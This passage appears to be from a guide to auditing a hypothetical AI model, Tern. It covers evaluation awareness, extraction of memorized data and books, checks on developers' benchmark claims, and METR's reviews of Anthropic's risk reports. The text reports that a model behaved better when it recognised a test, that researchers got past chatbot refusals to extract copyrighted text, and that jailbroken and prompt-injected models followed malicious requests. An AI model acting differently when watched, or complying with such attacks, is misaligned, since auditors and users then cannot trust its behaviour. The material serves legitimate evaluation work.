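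Auditors can estimate how much recognizing a test affects a model's behavior by suppressing the internal signals linked to that recognition and running the test again. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes Anthropic's experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When the researchers suppressed signals associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, which suggests that awareness had been improving its results. But the same signals may also help a model notice a real scam, so suppressing them could cause misbehavior that would not occur in normal use.

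None of these methods gives auditors the true rate in real use before release. To confirm that a realistic scenario or an internal signal predicts real behavior, auditors need records of that behavior, which a new model doesn't have. If Tern's results stay about the same across ordinary scenarios, replayed conversations and runs with the signals suppressed, the auditors can be more confident in them. If the results differ, the auditors should report all of them, including the worst.

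### From a thousand tests to a million uses

Even with perfectly realistic tests, auditors would have trouble detecting rare misbehavior. Suppose Tern behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests. By the same calculation as for the ten failed cyberattacks, its true misbehavior rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would still pass every test about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures, and a popular model may reach a million uses within hours.

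If n tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Auditors would need about 3 million clean tests to lower that limit to one failure in a million uses. If all 2,300 of Anthropic's simulated sessions were clean, the limit would be about 0.13%, or 1,300 failures in a million. Because the sessions come from only about 1,150 scenarios, the actual limit could be as high as 0.26%. Replaying old conversations helps because nobody has to write each one, and 100,000 clean replays would lower the limit to 30 in a million.

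The upper limit of 3,000 failures assumes that real use resembles the tests, which it usually doesn't, because auditors choose difficult situations on purpose. If Tern misuses a stray password in 3% of scenarios that contain one, but only one real session in 200 does, the expected rate is 0.03 × 0.005 = 0.00015, or 150 failures in a million sessions. Auditors can rarely measure before release how often real sessions will contain a stray password, so they should report the 3% with a description of the scenarios and let each downstream provider estimate how often its own product would create them. A provider whose agents encounter other people's passwords in nearly every session might expect closer to 30,000 failures in a million.

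Real use can also be worse than the tests. A million sessions will include situations that no auditor imagined, and some users will deliberately try to make the model misbehave. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that one group of unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. At that rate, a million completions could still include up to 100 cases. The harm depends on what the model can access, since deleting 100 databases does far more damage than writing 100 misleading summaries.

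## Testing for memorized personal data and copyrighted text

Tern's auditors have six days to find out whether the model can repeat personal data from its training text. If that text included a private email, for example, someone who typed its opening words might get the rest, including the sender's phone number. Auditors can use the same tests to check whether the model reproduces song lyrics or chapters of novels, which may expose the developer to copyright claims.

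A model has memorized a passage if somebody can recover the passage from its weights. Extraction means getting the model to write the passage out.

### How a model comes to store a passage

During pre-training, training on a passage adjusts the model's weights so that the model is slightly more likely to reproduce it. Most passages have little lasting effect, because billions of others change the weights in different ways. If a passage appears hundreds of times, though, its adjustments can add up until the exact original is the model's most likely continuation. However, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) note in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that researchers don't fully understand why models memorize some text and not the rest.

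Most of what we know about the causes comes from older models. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave the GPT-Neo models the beginnings of passages from their own training data and checked whether the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. Three things made a match more likely:

- Repetition. The models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times in the data, but did so much more often as the number of copies rose.
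- Model size. A model ten times larger reproduced about 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- Prompt length. The largest model reproduced 33% of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens, and 65% after 450.

These percentages are high because the researchers chose many repeated passages. They estimated from a random sample that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of its training data. They also tested GPT-2, which was trained on different text. It completed only 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of the matches were not easy guesses.

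An auditor can't tell from Tern's size alone how much it has memorized. Carlini, Lee and colleagues found that a 66-billion-parameter model from another family reproduced less of the same text than the smallest GPT-Neo, which had 125 million parameters. The larger model's developers had removed duplicates from its training data, but the data also differed in other ways, so the researchers couldn't tell which difference explained the result.

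### Planting a secret and measuring exposure

Developers can measure memorization by planting random strings, called canaries, in the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. They then had the model assign a probability to the same sentence with every possible nine-digit number, and ranked the numbers from most to least likely. A canary's exposure is

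exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

There are a billion possible numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 30. The planted number ranked first, and log₂(1) is 0, so its exposure was about 30 bits, the maximum. A number ranked 1,000th would score about 20, and one the model had learned nothing about would most likely rank near the middle of the list and score about 1. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model would need.

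The planted number was about 15 times as likely as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. Ranking a billion candidates takes a lot of computation, so Carlini, Liu and colleagues also showed how to estimate exposure from a sample.

The researchers used the method on Smart Compose, a Google product that suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on millions of users' messages. Even a canary that appeared 10,000 times in the training data reached an exposure of only about 10. The model gave it roughly 1,000 times the probability of a random phrase, which was still far too low for the researchers to extract it. Canaries that appeared only once showed no sign of memorization.

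Exposure can reveal memorization too weak to show up in a model's answers. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses it this way in fine-tuning experiments. But somebody has to plant the canaries before training, and Tern's auditors start work after it. They can ask whether the developer planted any and, if so, get the list and calculate exposure themselves. The result would show how readily Tern stores rare text, but not whose real phone numbers it has stored.

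### Matching the continuation, once or many times

For real passages, auditors usually take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it reproduces the other 50 exactly. The model picks its most likely token at each step, so one attempt gives a yes or no. Developers often report the results of this test when they release a model.

Products usually choose tokens partly at random, however, so a passage that doesn't appear on the first try may appear on the hundredth. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore proposes measuring how likely a passage is to come out over repeated tries. If q is the chance that the model writes the exact continuation on one try, the chance that it does so at least once in n independent tries is

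1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

To find how many tries give a chance p of success, auditors can solve this for n, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does:

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

With q = 1%, someone would need about 230 tries for a 90% chance of extracting the passage.

Auditors who can see token probabilities don't need those tries. They can run the passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to get q, as with the dangerous three-token answer. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, q is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a long exact match is very unlikely unless the model assigns an unusually high probability to almost every token. Auditors who see only the outputs would need about 3,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the model produce a passage with q = 0.1%, and would have to repeat this for every passage.

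### Two hundred books in fourteen models

Cooper and colleagues used this measure to find out how much of each of 200 books was stored in 14 models with public weights. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. Half were picked at random, and the other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

They took a 100-token passage from the beginning of each book, calculated q for the passage's second half, then moved forward ten characters and repeated this until the end. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 overlapping passages. They counted a passage as extracted if q was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside the second half of at least one extracted passage.

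To check that the threshold did not count lucky guesses as memorization, the researchers ran Meta's Llama models on books published after the models' training. The only passages that met the threshold were copyright notices and popular quotations, which appear in many other places. In one of these books, every other passage had a probability at least a trillion times lower than the threshold.

Coverage differed enormously between books and between models. The three models in this table had all trained on Books3, and the book by Richard Kadrey, *Sandman Slim*, was one of those in the lawsuit against Meta:

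| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, q of at least 1% | The same book, q of at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, q of at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 96% of *Harry Potter* and 49% of *The Alchemist*. Models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba covered 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*. Most models had memorized almost nothing from most of the books.

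High coverage shows only that a model stores a book in pieces, and recovering the book piece by piece would require half its text as prompts. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried to extract all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B in a single run. They gave the model the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue from its own output, and they added only the chapter headings. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers describe this as an extreme case.

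A developer may accurately report a low average extraction rate for a model that contains entire novels. Only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, although the model had memorized nearly all of *1984*.

### Commercial products with safeguards

Cooper and colleagues tested models without filters or the post-training that turns them into chatbots. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial products in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, but the researchers had to get around refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1.

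The team used different settings for each product, so these figures can't be used to rank the companies. Most of its attempts on other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Developers have since replaced all four models, and the results don't show how much a current one would reveal. But given these results, auditors shouldn't assume that a commercial product's safeguards will prevent it from reproducing memorized text.

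### When a model counts as anonymous

In the EU, the results of these tests can affect whether data protection law applies to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, wrote in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the data, the likelihood of someone extracting their personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

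The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and regulators decide case by case. They consider the cost and time an attack would take and what the attacker would already need to know. Suppose Tern outputs a phone number only after someone types 50 exact tokens of a private email. Few people could do that, whereas anyone could type a person's name. Tern's auditors should therefore record each leak and the prompt that produced it.

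Regulators may also expect more testing for a public model than for one that only a company's employees can use. If the model isn't anonymous, a company that deploys it may have to show that it appropriately checked whether the developer had processed the data lawfully. A finding that Tern memorized personal data could therefore require every downstream provider in the EU to make this check.

### Courts in Munich and London disagree about stored copies

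In November 2025, two courts reached different results on whether, under copyright law, a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of it.

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, sued OpenAI in Munich over nine songs. The Regional Court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form and held that this memorization was a reproduction under copyright law, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It ruled that OpenAI could neither store the lyrics in the model nor reproduce them in answers, as CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains. The court rejected OpenAI's defense that an exception allows copying for text and data mining, because a copy that remains in the finished model no longer serves that purpose, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

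In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the model's weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument, finding that the weights reflected patterns and features learned from the photographs but never stored the photographs themselves, as Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025) describes.

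The judgments conflict less than the results suggest, because the courts made different findings of fact. The Munich court found that the lyrics were in the model, and the London court found that the photographs were not. Extraction tests can help settle whether a model contains a particular work. Ahmed and colleagues point out that, in the two US judgments on training language models, the judges noted that the authors who sued had not presented compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books.

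Both European cases have gone to appeal. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that the OpenAI judgment was still under appeal on July 31, 2026, when the same Munich court ruled largely for GEMA against the AI music company Suno. The Suno decision is not yet final either. In the English case, Getty got permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case in November 2026. Getty argues that the weights can be an infringing copy even if they contain no actual copy. If the court agrees, a developer could be liable in England even if auditors had found no memorized text.

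The appeal matters most for models with public weights. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brought the weights into the UK, while the web version ran on servers outside the UK.

EU law is also unsettled. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, but the court doesn't have to follow its advisers. For now, auditors can report which works they extracted, how much of each, and how hard they were to extract, and leave the legal conclusion to lawyers.

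### Choosing passages and getting the training data

Testing every passage would take too long. Carlini, Lee and colleagues estimated that testing a model far smaller than today's on all of one 800-gigabyte dataset would have taken more than 30 years on a single graphics chip. They instead tested samples of about 50,000 passages, which took a few hours.

A random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall rate, but it will contain very few of the heavily repeated passages that models are most likely to store. To test those, Carlini, Lee and colleagues drew a second sample with a fixed number of passages for each combination of length and repeat count. Tern's auditors could do the same and add passages that would be especially harmful if released, such as medical records, passwords and home addresses. They should report results for the two samples separately, since the second will make memorization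 look much more common than it is.

A model may still leak many passages even if auditors extract none from a random sample. Suppose Tern's training data contain 10 million passages with personal data, and the auditors test a random 50,000 of them without extracting any. When n tests extract nothing, the upper limit on the extractable share is about 3/n, so up to about 0.006% of the passages, or 600, could still be extractable. The EDPB's test applies to every person in the data, so the developer couldn't call Tern anonymous based on this sample alone.

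Auditors need the training data to run these tests properly. Carlini, Lee and colleagues knew of no other way to find most memorized text, because the model may output a passage only after a long and exact prompt. Without the data, Tern's auditors could still test famous books and song lyrics, which the developer probably collected, but they couldn't guess the opening of a private email. If the developer won't release the data, it could run the auditors' code itself, as with users' private conversations, and return the q values with the names removed.

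Auditors also need comparison text that can't have been in the model's training data, like the newer books Cooper and colleagues used. If Tern completes a standard legal disclaimer, it may have learned the wording from many other contracts. If its output also matches a new document written in the same style, the auditors' threshold for counting a match as memorization is too low.

### What the remedies cost

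Removing duplicates from the training data is the most direct way to reduce memorization caused by repetition. In one comparison by Carlini, Lee and colleagues, it cut the share of extractable passages from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that had appeared fewer than 35 times. It did not help with passages that had appeared more than about 100 times, probably because the search missed slightly different copies. Finding near-copies in a huge dataset also takes a lot of computation. If auditors discover the problem after pre-training, the developer has to train the model again to benefit from removing duplicates.

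Differential privacy mathematically guarantees that no single training example has much influence on the finished model. Developers typically achieve it by capping each example's effect on the weights and adding random noise. In *The Secret Sharer*, it was the only method that eliminated the memorization of canaries, while common ways of preventing a model from fitting its data too closely were not enough. At least as of 2022, it also made training slower and more expensive and the model less capable. The guarantee covers only individual examples, so it gives little protection to a phone number or a novel that appears in thousands of documents.

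An output filter is the only one of these remedies that a developer can add in the last weeks before release. It compares the model's answers with a list of protected texts and blocks matches. It can miss a copy with a few words changed, and a stricter filter will also block legitimate quotations. The passage stays in the weights, so the EDPB treats output measures as a way to reduce leaks through queries, but one that may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model. Under the Munich judgment, blocking the lyrics in answers would still leave an unlawful copy in the model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* suggests that developers may have to combine filters with licenses or with retraining for future versions.

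If Tern's developer chooses a filter, the auditors should test the model with it on and off, as they do for other safeguards.

### Why failed extraction doesn't prove absence

An auditor who tests only with short prompts can miss most of the text a model has memorized. With 50-token prompts, Cooper and colleagues found memorized text in Llama 3.1 70B covering about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. With 800-token prompts, coverage rose to nearly 80%.

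Checking only the model's most likely output can also miss memorized text. In the experiment with the nine-digit number, the planted number began with 2, but the model's most likely first digit was 0. Anyone who entered "The random number is" and took the most likely digit at each step would have missed the planted number, even though the model ranked it first out of a billion possible numbers.

A refusal can hide stored text too. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so the 4.0% may reflect its safeguards more than what its weights store. Tern's auditors can avoid this problem by calculating q from token probabilities, which works even when the model would refuse. Exact matching misses more stored text, since one changed comma in 50 tokens counts as a failure.

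Auditors can strengthen a negative result by lengthening the prompts step by step. For several books, Cooper and colleagues found that coverage leveled off as prompts approached 800 tokens, and that some sections never became extractable. If Tern's results stay near zero at every length, it has probably memorized little of the tested text, though a better method might still extract more. The EDPB warns that passing tests against known attacks only shows resistance to those attacks, so the auditors should name the methods and prompt lengths they used instead of writing that Tern contains no personal data.

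## Checking the developer's claims against independent results

Tern's auditors now have their own results, and the developer has a draft system card with its own figures. Most customers will read only the system card, so the auditors should check whether another team can reproduce its figures.

### How to reproduce a claim

Nobody can check the claim that Tern is "a leading coding model," because no result would clearly contradict it. The auditors should ask for a claim that could be false, such as "The March 2 checkpoint, with a code editor and up to 50,000 tokens per question, solves 84% of these 500 coding questions on its first try." Changing any of these conditions could change the score.

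The auditors need the exact model and test setup behind the developer's reported score, including the prompts, software, computing budget and grading rules. They also need the developer's result on each question to compare with their own. They then rerun the test, or a random sample of questions that they pick themselves. If their score differs by more than chance would explain, they change one condition at a time until they find the cause.

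A claim can pass this check and still mislead. If the developer ran 30 tests and published only the ten on which Tern did best, auditors might reproduce all ten scores. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to define their own measures, not just validate the ones a company has chosen.

### Comparing 84% with 79%

Suppose the developer reports 84% on its 500 questions and the auditors get 79% on another 500 from the same source. Each score has its own margin of error, and the standard error of the difference combines the two:

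√(0.84 × 0.16 / 500 + 0.79 × 0.21 / 500) ≈ 0.0245

The 5-point gap is about two standard errors. If the scores differed only by chance, a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time. That justifies investigating, but it is weak evidence that the claim is false, especially if the auditors are checking many claims. Among 20 accurate scores, about one would show such a gap by chance.

If both sides used the same 500 questions, neither can have drawn easier ones, so this calculation allows too much for luck. The auditors should use a paired test on the questions where the two runs disagree, as in the comparison of Tern with Gull. The developer's run got 420 right and the auditors' run got 395. Suppose the developer's run alone was right on 35 questions and the auditors' run alone on 10. Luck would split those 45 questions roughly evenly, so the auditors calculate

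(35 − 10) / √(35 + 10) ≈ 3.7

The same 5-point gap is now 3.7 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. The auditors can't calculate this if the developer gives them only the total score.

Rerunning a sample takes less work but is less sensitive. With 100 of the 500 questions, the auditors might find a split of 7 to 2, which is only about 1.7 standard errors. They would probably let the claim stand, although the gap is the same size.

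### Llama 4 and the wrong model

When chance can't explain a gap between the developer's result and an independent one, the auditors should first check whether both sides tested the same model. In April 2025, Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second-place rating of 1417 on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a site that ranks models by user votes. But Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, which was different from the model people could download. When LMArena later ranked the downloadable version, it came 32nd.

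Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so a careful reader could have spotted the difference. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made this clearer.

Singh and colleagues found in The Leaderboard Illusion that Meta had also tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. Picking the best of 27 equally good versions on a 500-question test would inflate a score of 80% by about 3.6 points on average. That kind of luck can't explain a fall from 2nd place to 32nd, so most of the drop presumably came from real differences between the models. An auditor who asked only how many versions Meta had tested would have missed those differences.

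### o3 and several changes at once

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when given a great deal of computation. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

If OpenAI's score was 25% on 180 problems and Epoch's was 10% on 290, the gap is about four standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation. At least three other differences could have contributed. OpenAI had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use, it had probably spent more computation per problem than Epoch did, and the two sets of problems were different. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score, close to Epoch's, for o3 with less computation.

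Neither number was necessarily wrong, but a customer who expected the released o3 to solve a quarter of such problems would have been disappointed. Nobody can tell from the two totals how much each of the many differences mattered. Tern's auditors could separate the causes by running the released version on the developer's questions with the developer's budget, then lowering only the budget, and then switching only the questions.

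### GPT-6.2 Astra and the software around the model

Two testers can also get very different scores from the same weights and the same questions. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had shown a similar gap, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, which runs the test, explains that the setups differ in what the model can remember. A long game takes many separate requests to the model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both setups at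 six levels of reasoning effort (costs to the nearest $1,000):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Cost, standard setup | Cost, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
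| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The adapted setup cost less at every level of reasoning effort, so a bigger budget can't explain its higher scores. Reasoning effort made little difference to scores in the adapted setup, but in the standard setup they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort level. A developer that reported a standard-setup score without the effort level would leave out nearly as much information as one that didn't name the setup.

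The dispute about which setup is fair began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how GPT-5.6 Sol improved when it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. In one game, no leading model had gotten past the first level with the standard setup, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with OpenAI's. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score." ARC Prize published both results on the same day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports. (A harness is the software around a model.)

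That headline is exaggerated, because the adapted setup improved the model's memory but still left it to solve the games. However, OpenAI's result applies only to people who use the model in the same way. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models from different developers through the same minimal interface, and the adapted one to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. It now labels and publishes both results.

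The 100% score is more relevant to a company that plans to build on GPT-6.2 Astra with both memory features switched on. The 70.3% is the better guide if the company's software sends each request separately and keeps only written notes. The standard setup also still has room to show progress. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points above GPT-6 Astra's best result there, while the largest possible gain over GPT-6 Astra in the adapted setup was 0.1 points.

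### CAISI and the interests of the test-giver

An outside tester may have its own reasons to prefer one result. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing center, reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance and security. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though behind the leading American ones.

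CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented CAISI's DeepSeek results as proof that American AI was dominant and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. In its AI plan, the administration had also told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese government's positions. An evaluator with such a mission could report every score accurately and still bias the overall result through its choice of tests and comparisons.

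These interests are a reason to check CAISI's results. DeepSeek's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can download the same model and repeat the tests. They should also check what protections each model had, since a closed model may come with filters that downloaded weights lack. In that case, the tests are partly comparing finished products with a bare model.

An auditor can also compare a tester's scores with the developers' own. If the tester's scores are 6 points lower for American and Chinese models alike, the tester's setup probably lowers every model's score, and the ranking may still be sound. If they are 2 points lower for American models and 12 points lower for Chinese ones, the tester may have used prompts or tools that suit the American models, or the Chinese developers may have exaggerated their scores more. The auditor could find out by retesting both groups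 of models with each developer's recommended settings.

Private evaluators can also have ties to developers. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems. Epoch disclosed this only after OpenAI had announced o3's score.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Claims about safety are harder to check because they rarely come down to one score. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". In her view, companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to escape human control.

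Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) partly follows the structure she wants. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model acting against what people intend, divides the argument into eight numbered claims, some with supporting claims. Among them are that models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models may be more aware of being evaluated than it believes. Critics can now say which step they reject, but "low" and "unlikely" are still vague enough to dispute. A narrower claim, such as a 3% rate of misusing passwords in a given set of scenarios, would be easy to test but would cover much less of what people want to know.

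METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

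METR's reason for agreeing affects how long the conclusion stays valid. If the models are safe because they can't do enough damage, a more capable model will need a new argument even if its training and safeguards stay the same. Anthropic has released several models since July, and the October review doesn't show that those models pose low risk.

METR's doubt about detection also limits how much the verdict should reassure anyone. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a model's risk is high. A review would return a verdict of "low" in 90% of cases where the risk really is low, but also in 60% of cases where it is high. After a verdict of "low," the chance that the risk is high falls only to

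(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14

or 14%. If the review wrongly returned "low" in only 10% of the high-risk cases, the chance would fall to about 3%.

Jurkovic and colleagues call METR's review "relatively lightweight." They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked its reasoning but did not rerun its tests. Examples that appeared only in the internal version still changed METR's view of one claim, leading it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

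In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of its models automating research and development was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR would likely have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. An auditor should therefore report separately whether a claim seems true and whether the developer's evidence supports it.

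How a claim looks can also depend on where the developer sets its thresholds. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How independent the reviewers are

Readers often can't see METR's evidence, so they have to trust its judgment more than they would a test score. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help rival developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

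When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over 10 business days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The evaluation does not independently confirm the 212 scores.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

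METR's published criticisms suggest that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but removed nothing from it. Even an unused veto can make reviewers cautious, though, and readers might not learn that a company had blocked a review. Brundage and colleagues propose remedies such as waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. Neither would give METR the power to demand evidence, and only a law or a binding contract could answer that part of Gyges's objection.

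### Confirming that customers get the audited model

The auditors' work on Tern would be little use to customers if the developer released a different version from the one audited. Anyone can check public weights by comparing the hashes of the downloaded and audited files, but with a closed model, outsiders usually have to take the developer's word. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, for instance, the companies themselves confirmed that the models they shared were their most capable internal ones.

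Tern's auditors can partly check whether customers are getting the audited model by comparing answers. Before release, they send the audited checkpoint the same 200 short prompts twice, with random sampling turned off. The two runs might agree on 196 answers, with the other four changed by small differences in how the servers do arithmetic. After release, the auditors send the same prompts from an ordinary customer account that the developer doesn't know about. If only 150 answers match, customers are almost certainly getting a different model or different settings, while 195 matches would show no sign of a change.

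The best prompts for this check are ones where Tern gives two answers nearly equal probability, because a slight change to the weights can change which one is more likely. Benchmark scores are much less useful, since two different models can both get 79%. Matching answers can't rule out a change that affects only certain topics, or a switch to a weaker model at busy times. The auditors should repeat the check on several days, and with deeper access they could compare a hash of the weights on the developer's servers.

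### Error, selection or deceit

Auditors can't tell from one mismatch what the developer intended. An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong answer key, can raise or lower a score, so honest errors should not all favor the developer. Suppose the auditors rerun 20 of Tern's published scores and 17 come out lower than published. If higher and lower were equally likely and the tests were independent, 17 or more would come out lower in only about one audit in 800.

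The developer's scores may be higher than the auditors' because it picked its best results, or because it has had months to learn which prompts and tools suit Tern. Auditors with less practice would get lower scores on almost everything. They can test the second explanation by running the developer's own scripts. If the gaps remain, they should ask for a list of every run, including the unpublished ones. If the developer tested eight checkpoints and published one score, that is good evidence that it picked its best results.

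To show deceit, the auditors would need evidence that the developer knew a claim was false or misleading, such as messages between staff or altered logs. A four-week audit is unlikely to turn these up. The auditors should put the gap to the developer before they publish, because it may be able to explain the difference, and then report what they established:

The developer reported that Tern solved 84% of these questions with up to 50,000 tokens each. The auditors got 79% with the same checkpoint, questions and limit. When they raised the limit to 200,000 tokens, the score rose to 84%. The developer has confirmed that it used the higher limit and will correct the system card. The auditors have no evidence that the original statement was deliberately false.

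## Completing China's security assessment and filing

To offer the model to the public in China, Tern's developer would have to assess the service against a national standard, give officials accounts to test it with, and obtain a filing number. It couldn't negotiate the terms of this examination as it did with its auditors. The procedure covers the model's raw output and training data as well as the finished product, so it overlaps with a model-level audit, but it addresses a very different list of risks.

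### Which services must file

The legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" to carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. These are, roughly, services that could influence what large numbers of people think or do. According to the Library of Congress (2023), an earlier draft would have required an assessment before a company offered any generative AI service to the public, so the final text looks narrower.

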